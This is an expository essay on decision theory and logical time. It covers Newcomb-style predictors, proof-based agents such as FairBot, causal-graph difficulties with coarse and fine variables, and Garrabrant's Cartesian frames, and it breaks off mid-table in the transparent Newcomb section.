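An agent can do worse because it is able to run the predictor, even if it isn't trying to contradict the prediction. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, for example 1,000,000 steps against 1,000. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the big box is full. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without following the agent's million steps, because this reasoning is short. It therefore leaves the big box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler program that always took only the big box would have got $1,000,000.

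*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes this idea, building on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent searches for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that one yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do. The result depends on whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger logic.

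| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has the stronger logic | ZFC proofs up to length N | PA proofs of any length | Only the big box | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor has the stronger logic | PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to length N | Both | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. So taking only the big box yields $1,000,000, and the agent finds no proof of anything better.

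In the second case, if the predictor filled the box, the agent could trace the predictor's search, confirm that the box is full, and prove that taking both yields $1,001,000. Since it looks for that proof first, it would take both. If the predictor left the box empty, the agent could prove that taking both yields $1,000 and would find no proof of a higher payoff, so it would again take both. All this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

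A commenter on the post noted that the agent in the second case doesn't know that the predictor's logic is consistent, and that the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would yield $0 and doesn't prove it would yield $1,000,000.

If the agent is making a mistake, it is relying on the order in which the forecast and the decision are derived, when it should rely on which depends on the other. The agent holds the forecast fixed while it chooses because the forecast takes less work to compute than the decision, even though the forecast depends on what it chooses.

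### Deciding before finding out

Nesov suggested that the agent should decide before it learns the forecast. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent adopts a rule: if it proves within its first M steps that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it will take both boxes. If both reason soundly, the agent can't find that proof that early, because it would then take both boxes and the predictor would have proved something false. The agent may still find a proof that if it takes only the big box, the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and it then takes only the big box immediately.

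Wei Dai objected that the agent would eventually find the forecast by simulating the predictor. Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could compute, and that the agent stops before it has time to run the simulation. Stopping early might also keep the agent simple enough that the weak predictor can predict it. Nesov left open the problem of proving that this works.

He also suggested that an agent might count as controlling an event if the agent can't predict the event outright but can predict it by assuming that it makes a particular decision. By this standard, the agent controls the forecast until it works out what the forecast is.

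Demski (2017) gives a version for logical inductors in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time f(n) and uses it to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on the beliefs of an inductor that has run for the full time n. If n is 1,000,000 and f(n) is its base-2 logarithm, the agent chooses its policy at about stage 20. If the weak predictor forecasts at stage 1,000, the policy comes before the forecast in the derivation order and the act comes after it.

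The predictor can repeat the short computation that selects the policy, so it responds to whichever policy the agent selects. If it fills the big box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the best policy is to take only that box, whatever the result of the later computation. If it fills the big box whenever that confidence is at least 95%, the agent does slightly better by one-boxing just over 95% of the time and taking both boxes otherwise, for an average of almost $1,000,050.

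An agent that searches for proofs can't easily copy this trick. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post in which Demski proposed the two stages, explains why. An agent that always stopped early could reason that if it one-boxes, there will be a short proof of this for the predictor to find. But an agent that wants to stop early only when stopping helps must stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, and late enough to have checked that the predictor's logic won't lead to false results. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that any proof length satisfies both conditions. The obstacle is a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which limits how far a logic can prove its own proofs reliable. An inductor needs only a high enough probability that the predictor is reliable, not a proof, so a suitable window is likely to exist. The merger of length and strength therefore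 has some practical importance.

### How early is early enough?

In another comment on that post, Demski argues that the less an agent thinks before deciding, the more things come after its decision in logical time. An agent that decides early can still choose to wait, but one that decides late can't go back and decide earlier. Demski also sees an advantage in deciding first in games such as chicken, where each player tries to predict the other.

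But early beliefs are poor. At stage 20, a logical inductor's beliefs would contain almost no information about the options it was choosing between. Demski calls his method a "dirty hack". His results cover only what happens as n grows, and he gives no principle for choosing f.

The choice of f matters in the following bet. A predictor looks at a digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an odd digit. Before computing the digit, the agent should expect a policy of paying to gain it $4,950. Demski's agent therefore adopts that policy if the digit is too hard to compute by f(n). If the digit is odd and easy enough to compute by then, the agent knows that it will lose money and refuses. Its answer depends on which digit the predictor picked, although the odds and payoffs are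 the same for any digit. Demski accepts this as a trade-off, since an agent could agree to bets on easier digits only by trusting cruder beliefs.

Some facts may come too early for any f. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never have existed. It would have to adopt a policy of planting flowers before it could work out that it exists. This may be impossible if the agent's axioms already describe it, or if it starts with data from its senses.

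In a later reply, Martín Soto argued that the problem of choosing f has no general solution. An agent must wait long enough to learn what it needs, but if it waits too long, it also learns things it would have done better to ignore. It can know which things those are only if it has already thought about them or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

One could also accept the loss and have an agent take account of everything it computes. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, which is a considerable advantage. It would do badly against weak predictors, and how much that matters depends on how often it meets them.

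### Proofs that are not "true inputs"

Garrabrant returned to agent simulates predictor in 2020, in a comment under *Time in Cartesian Frames*. He imagined that the agent receives a proof of what it will do and then must choose. Its choice determines whether it receives that proof at all. He wanted to say that deciding how to respond to the proof is "earlier" than the proof, in logical time or some generalized notion of causality.

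Suppose the proof shows that the agent will take only the big box. A sound predictor can give this proof only to an agent that would respond by taking only the big box, since otherwise its conclusion would be false. The agent's response therefore restricts which proofs are possible, just as the response to a full transparent box determines whether the predictor fills it. This dependence holds even if the proof takes 1,000 steps and the agent's deliberation takes 1,000,000.

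Garrabrant added that the proof has to compress the agent's deliberation, or the agent couldn't comprehend it. He inferred that some details of the proof are not "true inputs". An ordinary input, such as the colour of a light, can take any of its values regardless of how the agent would respond, but a proof about the agent is constrained by that response. If the agent's choice varied with the wording of line 500, for instance, the proof would have to take account of its own line 500. A short proof is possible only if the agent's choice ignores most such details.

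Garrabrant thought that the "agent simulates predictor" problem makes sense only if the full proof is not a true input. He didn't give a test for which parts of the proof are true inputs. He hoped that Cartesian frames, his formalism for agents and environments, would help by making being an input a matter of degree.

### Partial information about a computation

Nesov has since proposed ordering states of partial information about a computation. He takes the idea from Scott domains, mathematical structures used to describe what programs compute. One state comes before another if the second contains all the information in the first and possibly more. A program that prints π passes through "3", "3.1" and "3.14", each later than the one before. If two states conflict, as "3.1" and "3.2" do, neither comes before the other.

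Some statements, such as "the output begins with 3.1", remain true as the information grows. Others can become false, such as "the program has printed fewer than five digits", which is true only at first. Nesov wants agents to reason only with statements that remain true, so that what they know stays valid as they make further decisions.

In Newcomb's problem, a state can record the agent's choice and the contents of the big box, with a question mark for anything the computation hasn't yet fixed. Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. If the agent takes only the big box without consulting the forecast, the state goes from (?, ?) to (one box, ?) to (one box, full). The choice comes first because the predictor can't act until the copy has chosen. If the agent and its copy instead wait for the forecast before choosing, the predictor and the copy wait for each other, and the state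 stays at (?, ?) forever.

A predictor that takes a shortcut can fill the box while the agent's choice is still undecided. Nesov distinguishes between how far a computation has got and how much someone knows about it. A 1,000-step proof of what the agent will do adds to the predictor's knowledge but doesn't advance the agent's own computation. The derivation order treats both as progress along a single list, so the decision's position on that list depends on who is doing the proving.

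Nesov hopes that this will help with "spurious" proofs. If an agent takes both boxes, the statement "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0" is trivially true, because its first half is false. An agent that found this statement too early might take both boxes because of it, which would make the statement true. An agent that reasoned from the logical moment of its decision, using nothing that comes later in logical time, might avoid this. Another commenter replied that what matters in a modelling language is how well it models what people want it to model. Nesov answered that he had only a sense of direction on this and a lot of theory to study.

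## Loops between a decision and its predicted effects

Dependence sometimes seems to run in both directions. A person drives to the shop because they will eat dinner later, and they eat dinner because they drove to the shop. If each event comes after whatever it depends on, dinner comes both before and after the drive. In *Saving Time* (2021), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garrabrant proposed to solve this problem by separating a rough description of an event from the event in full detail.

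### How the loop arises

His argument has four steps:

1. Time is causality. In a causal graph, arrows run from earlier nodes to later ones, and Garrabrant takes that order to be what time is.
2. An agent models the consequences of its possible actions and chooses an action because of them.
3. The consequences therefore cause the action, even though they come later by the clock.
4. The action causes the consequences in the ordinary way.

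Steps 3 and 4 form a cycle. Garrabrant's short phrase for step 3 is "agency is time travel".

Step 1 is stronger than the principle that causes precede effects, which Reisach and colleagues use to rule out cycles. Garrabrant can't rely on clock time as they do, because he wants to derive time from causality. He cares about the result because agents learn and make commitments over time, and he thinks many models of learning rest on a confused idea of time.

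Step 3 looks weakest, because an agent acts on its model of the future, which may be wrong. If a trader buys shares because she expects the price to rise, and it falls, then a rise can't have caused the purchase. Even if the price does rise, her expectation was enough to make her buy. Her model comes first, then the purchase, then the price, so there is no cycle.

Part of step 3 holds despite this objection. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%, and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,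 and choosing left gets it with probability 30%. If the cheese were on the right only 10% of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this would choose left.

Kenton and colleagues represent this by pairing each variable with a "mechanism", the rule that produces the variable's value. Arrows between the ordinary variables run from the mouse's decision to its position and from there to its reward. Arrows between the mechanisms run back from those for position and reward to the one for the decision. They note that these backward arrows closely match Garrabrant's view of agency.

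However, the backward arrows start from the odds of the cheese being in each place, not from its actual location on a given day. If someone moves the cheese once and the mouse has no chance to learn of it, the mouse still goes right. So a lone agent produces no cycle, provided the graph has separate nodes for the general pattern and the particular outcome. Kenton and colleagues do allow cycles among mechanisms, and two agents that each adapted to the other's rule would produce one.

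### Newcomb's problem under two orders

Garrabrant imagines someone running a physics simulation of Newcomb's problem and tracking every atom. For that person, it is useful to say that the boxes are filled before the agent chooses. But the same atoms make up an agent, and Garrabrant thinks this agent shouldn't decide as though it were helpless to change anything.

One response is to keep both a physics-first order, in which the box is filled before the agent chooses, and an agent-first order, in which the choice comes first. Garrabrant thinks this is correct but incomplete. He expects there to be many such orders and hopes they are connected in predictable ways.

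Another response is to deny that there is any decision to place, on the grounds that the agent's nature fixes both the forecast and the act, and the sense of choosing in between is an illusion. But this would apply to any deterministic agent, whether or not anyone predicts it. A chess program's moves follow from its code and the position, yet it still has to compare moves to select one. We could refuse to call this comparison a decision, but we would still have to place it in the logical order, because an accurate forecast depends on its result.

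Garrabrant returned to the case in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a podcast interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan. He said there is no real loop if the prediction is perfect and the agent can't see it. What the agent does is a single point in logical time, and it leads both to the boxes being filled and to the agent taking them. The problem feels loopy only because logical time and physical time run in different directions. Distinguishing these two orders is enough to explain this case, but Garrabrant's next case is harder.

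### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One program, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

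When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems circular. Löb's theorem shows that they do cooperate. It states that, for any statement φ, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. PA can prove this implication from the programs' source code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ, so the FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

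A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots limited to proofs of length k still cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small for them to complete any proof, they defect. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold for k as an open problem. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of how nine programs that act on proofs about each other play in pairs.

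Garrabrant wants to say that each FairBot's cooperation causes the other's. A physics-first order doesn't capture this, since the programs could run simultaneously on separate machines. An agent-first order would put the first program's choice earlier from one standpoint and the second's earlier from the other. Garrabrant considers this option but thinks the loop is an important part of the structure. He is also unsure which direction of time to associate with which program.

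The loop leaves only one possible outcome. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". If each program matched the other's choice, the only condition would be that A holds if and only if B does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy it, and two programs that tried to determine each other's choice by simulation would never finish. With two FairBots, A holds if and only if B is provable, and B holds if and only if A is provable. Barasz and colleagues use a theorem showing that conditions of this kind have only one solution.

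These conditions also show a gap in the loop. The first program's action depends on whether there is a proof that the second will cooperate, and "B is provable" is a different statement from B. Garrabrant's remedy uses a gap like this.

Feedback loops are easier to remove. A thermostat turns on the heater because the room is cold, and the heater warms the room. Labeling each variable with a time removes this cycle, as it did with the two doses of aspirin. Garrabrant says we could regard such a cyclic graph as a projection of a larger system with an extra time dimension, though he thinks the projection is still useful. The FairBots play only once, so they have no earlier and later rounds to separate.

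### Putting a coarse version first

Garrabrant's remedy is to let an abstract version of something come at a different time from a detailed version of it. He applies it to three of the cases.

| Case | What comes first | What comes after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by consequences | An abstract model of the consequences | The choice, then the physical consequences |
| Newcomb's problem | An abstract model of the action | The filling of the boxes, then the full action |
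| Two FairBots | An abstract proof of cooperation | The full runs of both programs |

In Newcomb's problem, the coarse fact might be that the agent takes only the big box. The full action would include how long the agent deliberated, what they wrote down, and which hand they used. If the boxes are transparent, it would also include their reaction to seeing the money. The contents of the boxes can then depend on the coarse fact, and some of the details can depend on the contents, without creating a cycle.

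The FairBots fit this pattern well, since a proof can be far shorter than the run that finds it. A program that tries every string from a ten-symbol alphabet in order of length must check more than 10⁴⁹ shorter strings before it reaches a proof 50 symbols long. The proof therefore comes before the full run in the derivation order too, at least if we count the work of checking the proof rather than finding it.

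On AXRP, Garrabrant said that the need for abstraction is clearest when the agent can partly simulate its predictor. The agent then sees a prediction of its own action while still working out that action, so the action seems to come before itself. But the agent can't see a complete record of its computation, because the record would have to fit inside the computation. It can only see something more abstract, such as a proof about what it will do, which can come earlier than the full computation.

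Filan objected that guesses can be wrong, so an agent's model is not strictly a function of what really happens. In the trader's case, leaving out details of what the price did would never turn a fall into the rise she expected. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that a simplified description can still treat one thing as if it determined another. For example, two calculators might disagree if one broke, but for most purposes we can assume they won't.

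So the remedy applies only to models and predictions that are accurate at some level of description. This restriction matters little in a case like the trader's, because her expectation could differ from the outcome. It is therefore a separate variable, and there is no cycle to remove.

### Why causal graphs resist the remedy

A coarse version of an action is awkward to put in a causal graph because it is a function of finer versions. If the full action and a coarse version are both nodes, the natural arrow runs from the full action to the coarse one, but Garrabrant's remedy needs the coarse version to come first.

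Filan gave an example of the loop that the natural arrow creates. A Go player imagines what will follow a move, makes the move, and then sees it follow. If the player's model is a function of what actually happens, arrows run from the outcome to the model, from the model to the move, and from the move back to the outcome. Garrabrant would rather draw the first arrow from the coarse model to the outcome. He said a graph should at least connect the two with an undirected link to represent "logical entanglement".

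Reversing the arrow leads to another difficulty. Let C be the coarse action, B the contents of the big box and A the full action, and suppose we draw

C → B → A.

Nothing stops us from adding a node C′ for the coarse action as worked out from the full one:

C → B → A → C′.

C′ introduces no new possibilities, because it always has the same value as C. Garrabrant asks what then prevents us from swapping the two:

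C′ → B → A → C.

The coarse action comes first in one graph and last in the other. Because C and C′ never differ, no observation could be evidence for one graph over the other.

One reply is that the nodes play different roles. In the original graph, changing C would change the contents of the box, but changing C′ would not. This is a good answer for physical copies. If C is a note in the predictor's file, for instance, someone could alter it without changing the agent's later action. But if C and C′ both stand for the fact that the agent takes only the big box, nobody can change one without changing the other.

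Garrabrant told Filan that his deepest disagreement with the usual theory of causal graphs is over "variable non-realism", the view that there is nothing real about a variable beyond the information it contains. If X and X′ are copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them Y depends on. C and C′ are the same partition, so they can't have different places in an order of partitions.

Another reply is to add a common logical cause, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with the output of the agent's decision function. This seems to work for exact copies of a program, since they compute the same function, but FairBots don't have to be copies. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and search for proofs in different formal systems.

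The obvious candidate for a common cause is then the theorem that both programs cooperate. But anyone who watched the two runs could learn the same fact from them, so we could put a second copy of it after the runs and ask again which copy comes first. A common cause may still be the right answer, but its supporters need a reason to put it before the runs.

### A vector and its mean

Even if we choose a direction for the arrows, there may be no graph that fits. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a list of numbers X, its mean Y, and a variable Z equal to Y plus random noise. X is the detailed variable, Y is a coarse version of it, and Z is an effect of Y.

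For a small version of the example, toss two fair coins and count each head as 1 and each tail as 0. X is the pair of results, such as (0, 1), and Y is 0, 1/2 or 1. Let the noise be 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, whatever the coins do. Three things are then true:

- X and Z are independent given Y. If Y is 1/2, X is equally likely to be (0, 1) or (1, 0), whatever Z is.
- Y and Z are independent given X. If X is (0, 1), Y is 1/2, whatever Z is.
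- Z is not independent of X and Y together. If Z is 0, Y must be 0 and X must be (0, 0).

D-separation is the rule for reading independences from a causal graph. Under this rule, two variables are independent given a third if holding the third fixed blocks every path between them. Suppose a graph reflects the last fact in the list, so that an open path leads from Z to X or Y. We can follow this path from Z until it first reaches one of them.

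If the path from Z reaches Y before X, then X isn't on the stretch between Z and Y, so holding X fixed can't block that stretch. The graph then fails to show that Y and Z are independent given X. If the path reaches X first, holding Y fixed can't block the stretch between Z and X, and the graph fails to show that X and Z are independent given Y. So no graph can show exactly the right independences, and the three simplest candidates each miss one.

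| Graph | Shows that X and Z are independent given Y | Shows that Y and Z are independent given X |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Yes | No |
| X ← Y → Z | Yes | No |
| Y → X → Z | No | Yes |

The first graph puts the detailed variable before the coarse one, and the second puts the coarse one first, as Garrabrant's remedy requires. Both graphs show the same independences, so we couldn't use this kind of evidence to choose between them even if we ignored the independence that neither shows. Garrabrant and colleagues add that D-separation, which extends the rule to nodes that are functions of their parents, doesn't cover this case either.

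Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor can have the same structure. Let X be the agent's full action, Y whether the agent takes only the big box, and Z the forecast. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the details of the action, the same two independences hold. Once we know which boxes the agent takes, the details are irrelevant to the forecast. The full action also determines which boxes the agent takes, so the forecast adds no information about Y once we know X.

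How much this matters depends on what the graph is for. X → Y → Z omits an independence that follows from Y being the mean of X, but it doesn't imply any false ones, so someone who already knows how the variables work can safely use it to predict the effects of changing them.

The omission matters more to someone trying to learn the order from data. Judea Pearl, who developed the standard theory of causal graphs, showed how to infer arrows from patterns of independence. That inference usually assumes that the graph shows every independence in the data, and no graph can do that here. Garrabrant said on AXRP that he values this ability to infer order more than any other part of Pearl's theory, but that it works much less well when some variables are functions of others.

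## Time in Cartesian frames

Causal graphs start with a fixed list of variables and the arrows between them. In 2020, the year before his essay on loops, Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, which start with only what an agent could do, what its environment could do, and which possible world each combination would produce. He hoped to derive the agent's inputs and outputs, and the order of events, from the pattern of results instead of assuming them.

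### Options, control and observation

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of options, one from A and one from E. If A and E are finite, we can write the frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in each cell, like the payoff table of a two-player game.

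A world here is a complete history, so a row can be a policy that covers years of action. The name alludes to Descartes's separation of the soul from the physical world. Demski and Garrabrant had criticized standard theories of choice for separating the agent from its environment in a similar way, as Alexei is separated from his video game. A Cartesian frame keeps this separation, but as one of many ways to divide up the same worlds. In one frame the agent can be a sports team, and in another it can be a single player, with the teammates as part of the environment. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) develops the mathematics, taking as its basic building block an agent that can freely choose from a set of actions.

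In one of Garrabrant's examples, the agent either takes an umbrella or doesn't, and the environment supplies rain or sun.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

A fact about the world corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it holds. The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S. It controls S if it can do both. In the table above, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains.

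The agent can observe S if it can make any of its choices conditional on S. For any two rows a₀ and a₁, there must be a row that carries out "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". Each entry in that row that is in S must match a₀'s entry in the same column, and each entry that is not in S must match a₁'s.

By this definition, the agent above can't observe the rain, because it has no row for taking the umbrella only when it rains. If we add that row and one for taking the umbrella only when it's sunny, the agent can observe the rain.

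This differs quite a bit from the everyday meaning of "observe". A bystander with only one row counts as observing everything, since that row trivially carries out every conditional policy. An agent that controls everything observes nothing, which is odd if observing means looking something up.

Control is also odd in that adding a column can remove it. Suppose we add a third column in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born, so that every row has the same entry there. The agent now controls nothing. It can't ensure that it has an umbrella, because the meteor might hit, and it can ensure "umbrella or meteor" but can't prevent it. Garrabrant fixes this by deleting the column, which he calls assuming that there is no meteor. The agent then regains control of whether it has an umbrella.

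### Why nobody observes what they control

Garrabrant proved that no fact is both observable and controllable, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose a column contains a world in S, from row a₁, and a world outside S, from row a₀. If the agent could observe S, it would have a row for "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". If that row's entry in this column were in S, it would have to match a₀'s entry, which is outside S. If the entry were outside S, it would have to match a₁'s entry, which is in S. No such row can exist, so S is observable only if every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. An agent that controls S has one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so every column contains worlds of both kinds and S is not observable.

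The impossible row is related to the contrary agent, which takes both boxes if the big one is full and one box if it is empty.

The condition on columns is necessary but not sufficient. In the first umbrella table, the weather is the same throughout each column, yet the agent can't observe the weather because the table lacks the conditional rows.

Garrabrant saw a hint of an arrow of time in this result, since whatever an agent can observe must come before whatever it controls. He compared recovering the arrow to working out the order of moves in a game from its payoff table. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other either 6 or 3 of 12 units. The other player can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing.

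Suppose the worlds record the offer and the response. The responder has four policies, one for each way of answering the two offers, and can therefore observe the offer. The proposer can't observe the response, because if the responder's policy is to accept 6 and reject 3, the proposer's choice determines the response. That column of the proposer's table therefore contains both acceptance and rejection. We can tell from this pattern that the responder moves second, even with every label removed.

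### Yosef and Zoe

An agent that acts more than once causes a difficulty, because it can learn something between actions. In Garrabrant's example, Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second, and then Yosef picks the third.

Zoe has four policies: pick 0, pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit, or pick the opposite of it. Yosef has eight, because he picks the first digit and one of four ways to pick the third.

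| Yosef's first digit | Yosef's third digit | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies the first | Zoe reverses the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0 | 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0 | Copies the second | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0 | Reverses the second | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1 | Copies the second | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
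| 1 | Reverses the second | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef can't observe the second digit in this frame. The last two columns are mixed, because when Zoe copies or reverses his first digit, he determines hers. However, Yosef does know Zoe's digit by the time he picks his last one.

To represent this, Garrabrant moves Yosef's first choice into the environment, which he calls externalizing the first digit. It works as follows:

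1. Group Yosef's rows by the first digit they produce. This gives two groups of four.
2. Let each new row pick one old row from each group. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to do this.
3. Let each new column specify a group as well as one of Zoe's policies. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 columns.
4. Merge the columns that are identical. If the first digit is 0, for example, Zoe gets the same result by copying it as by picking 0. Four columns remain, one for each combination of the first two digits.

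The 8-by-4 table has become a 16-by-4 table. Each of the 16 rows is a rule for picking the third digit given the first two. For instance, the rule "copy the second digit" gives 000, 011, 100 and 111 in the four columns.

Yosef can now observe the second digit. Given any two rules, there is a third that follows one of them when the second digit is 0 and the other when it is 1.

Yosef has more rows after losing a choice because the environment now supplies the first digit, so his policy has to cover both cases. In the first table, a row that picks 0 as its first digit doesn't need to include what Yosef would have done after picking 1.

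Garrabrant turns this into a general definition. For partitions T and V of W, V is observable after time T if the agent can observe V in the frame that results from externalizing T. In this example, T partitions W by first digit and V partitions it by second digit.

### Time as a sequence of finer partitions

A partition can represent a time by grouping together all the histories that agree up to that point. At the start, all histories are in one part, and by the end each is in its own. Each partition is finer than the one before, because histories that have already diverged stay in separate parts.

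A coarse description therefore comes before any finer one in the same sequence. Garrabrant couldn't get this order from an arrow in a causal graph.

Externalizing each partition in turn gives a sequence of frames. Each frame represents the agent from that time onwards, not at a single moment. For Yosef, the sequence looks like this:

| Time | Size of the table after merging duplicates | Digits Yosef controls | Digits Yosef observes |
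|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 by 4 | First and third | None |
| After the first digit | 16 by 4 | Third | First and second |
| After the second digit | 16 by 4 | Third | First and second |
| After the third digit | 1 by 8 | None | All |

The middle two frames are identical because Yosef makes no choice between the first digit and the second, so he has no new choice to externalize. He therefore counts as observing Zoe's digit "after the first digit", even though she hasn't yet picked it in physical time. "After time T" means something like "for the choices the agent has left", which is closer to a dependence order than to physical time.

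In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gives the example of a chess game in which Alice plays white and Bob plays black. In the frame for the whole game, Alice can't observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. If we externalize her first move, she can observe Bob's first move. By her third move, she has lost control of her first two moves and can observe Bob's first two.

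Garrabrant proved that this pattern holds in general. As the partitions get finer, the agent never gains control of anything new, and it can still observe everything it could observe before.

The first half holds because an early agent can do whatever a later one can. Suppose Yosef can ensure S after he picks the first digit. He then has a rule that keeps the world in S whichever first digit the environment supplies. At the start, he could pick any first digit and plan to follow the same rule, so he could already ensure S. The same argument applies to preventing S.

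For the second half, suppose Yosef can observe S at the start, and take any two of his later rules. Once we fix the first digit, each rule amounts to one of his original rows. Because he can observe S, he has a row that follows one of these if S holds and the other if it doesn't. This row has the same first digit as both, since it agrees with one or the other in every column. Combining these rows, one for each first digit, gives a later rule that follows one of the two rules if S holds and the other if it doesn't.

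In his essay for MIRI, Garrabrant compared the passage of time to a ritual that destroys opportunities and creates knowledge. These two results are an exact version of that idea. In the discussion accompanying the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Ramana Kumar said he had formalized Cartesian frames in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs.

### Distinguishing worlds or eliminating them

A more familiar way to represent learning is to cross off possibilities. If Yosef picks 0, we could delete the four worlds that begin with 1. That would leave a table with four rows and two columns, in which each row assigns a third digit to each of Zoe's possible digits.

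Externalizing deletes nothing, so even after Yosef has picked 0, the frame includes what he would have done if he had picked 1. Each of his 16 rules combines one of four ways of responding to Zoe after a first digit of 0 with one of four ways of responding after a first digit of 1.

Garrabrant calls the first picture "updateful" and the second "updateless". In the updateful picture, time passes as the agent eliminates possible worlds. In the updateless picture, time passes as the worlds become distinguishable, and the agent keeps evaluating policies across all of them. He considers the updateless picture better motivated and uses it in his definition of time.

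The choice makes no practical difference to Yosef, since nothing that happens after he picks 0 depends on what he would have done after picking 1. But it matters in the bet on a digit of π, where the predictor pays out on an even digit only if the agent would have paid on an odd one. An agent that eliminated the even case on learning that the digit is odd would see no reason to pay.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

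We can apply the same definitions to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor is perfect and fills the big box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent has four policies, and the environment has one option, to forecast correctly.

| Policy | Resulting world |
|---|---|
| Take only the big box, full or empty | Full, one box |
| Take only the big box if it is full, and both if it is empty | Full, one box |
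| Take both if the big box is full, and only the big box if it is empty | Empty, one box |
| Take both, full or empty | Empty, both boxes |

The table contains three worlds. The fourth, in which the big box is full and the agent takes both, doesn't appear because no policy leads to it.

The agent controls the contents of the big box, because the first row ensures that it is full and the last row ensures that it is empty. The agent therefore can't observe the contents. To observe them, it would need, among other things, a row for "if the box is full, do what the last row does; otherwise, do what the first row does". No such row can exist, because a result with a full box would have to match the last row, where the box is empty, and a result with an empty box would have to match the first row, where the box is full.

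The agent can see into the box, but it is not free to respond in any way it likes without affecting what it sees. Garrabrant reached the same conclusion about this problem in 2021, using a different definition of observation.

Externalizing the contents puts the first two policies in one group, since both lead to a full box, and the last two in another. Each new row is a choice of one policy from each group. The choice within the first group doesn't affect the resulting world, so two distinct rows remain.

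| | Big box full | Big box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the big box if it is empty | Full, one box | Empty, one box |
| Take both if it is empty | Full, one box | Empty, both boxes |

The agent can now observe the contents, but it still can't take both boxes when the big box is full. Both rows have the same entry in the first column, because every policy that leads to a full box takes only that box. Strictly speaking, the agent no longer controls anything, for the same reason as in the meteor example. If we delete the first column by assuming that the big box is empty, the agent controls how many boxes it takes.

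Externalizing the contents splits the agent's policy in two. The forecast depends only on the response to a full box, so that response moves into the environment along with the contents, while the response to an empty box is still up to the agent. In the dependence order, the response to a full box likewise comes before the forecast. But in the frame it has the same time as the contents, not an earlier one, because the two always vary together.

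With opaque boxes and a perfect predictor, the frame has two rows and one column, and its worlds are "full, one box" and "empty, both boxes". Externalizing the contents externalizes the whole decision and leaves the agent with a single row, so there is nothing left to put in time order.

The split doesn't require a perfect predictor. We can represent errors with a second column.

| Policy | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
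|---|---|---|
| One box, full or empty | Full, one box | Empty, one box |
| One box if full, both if empty | Full, one box | Empty, both boxes |
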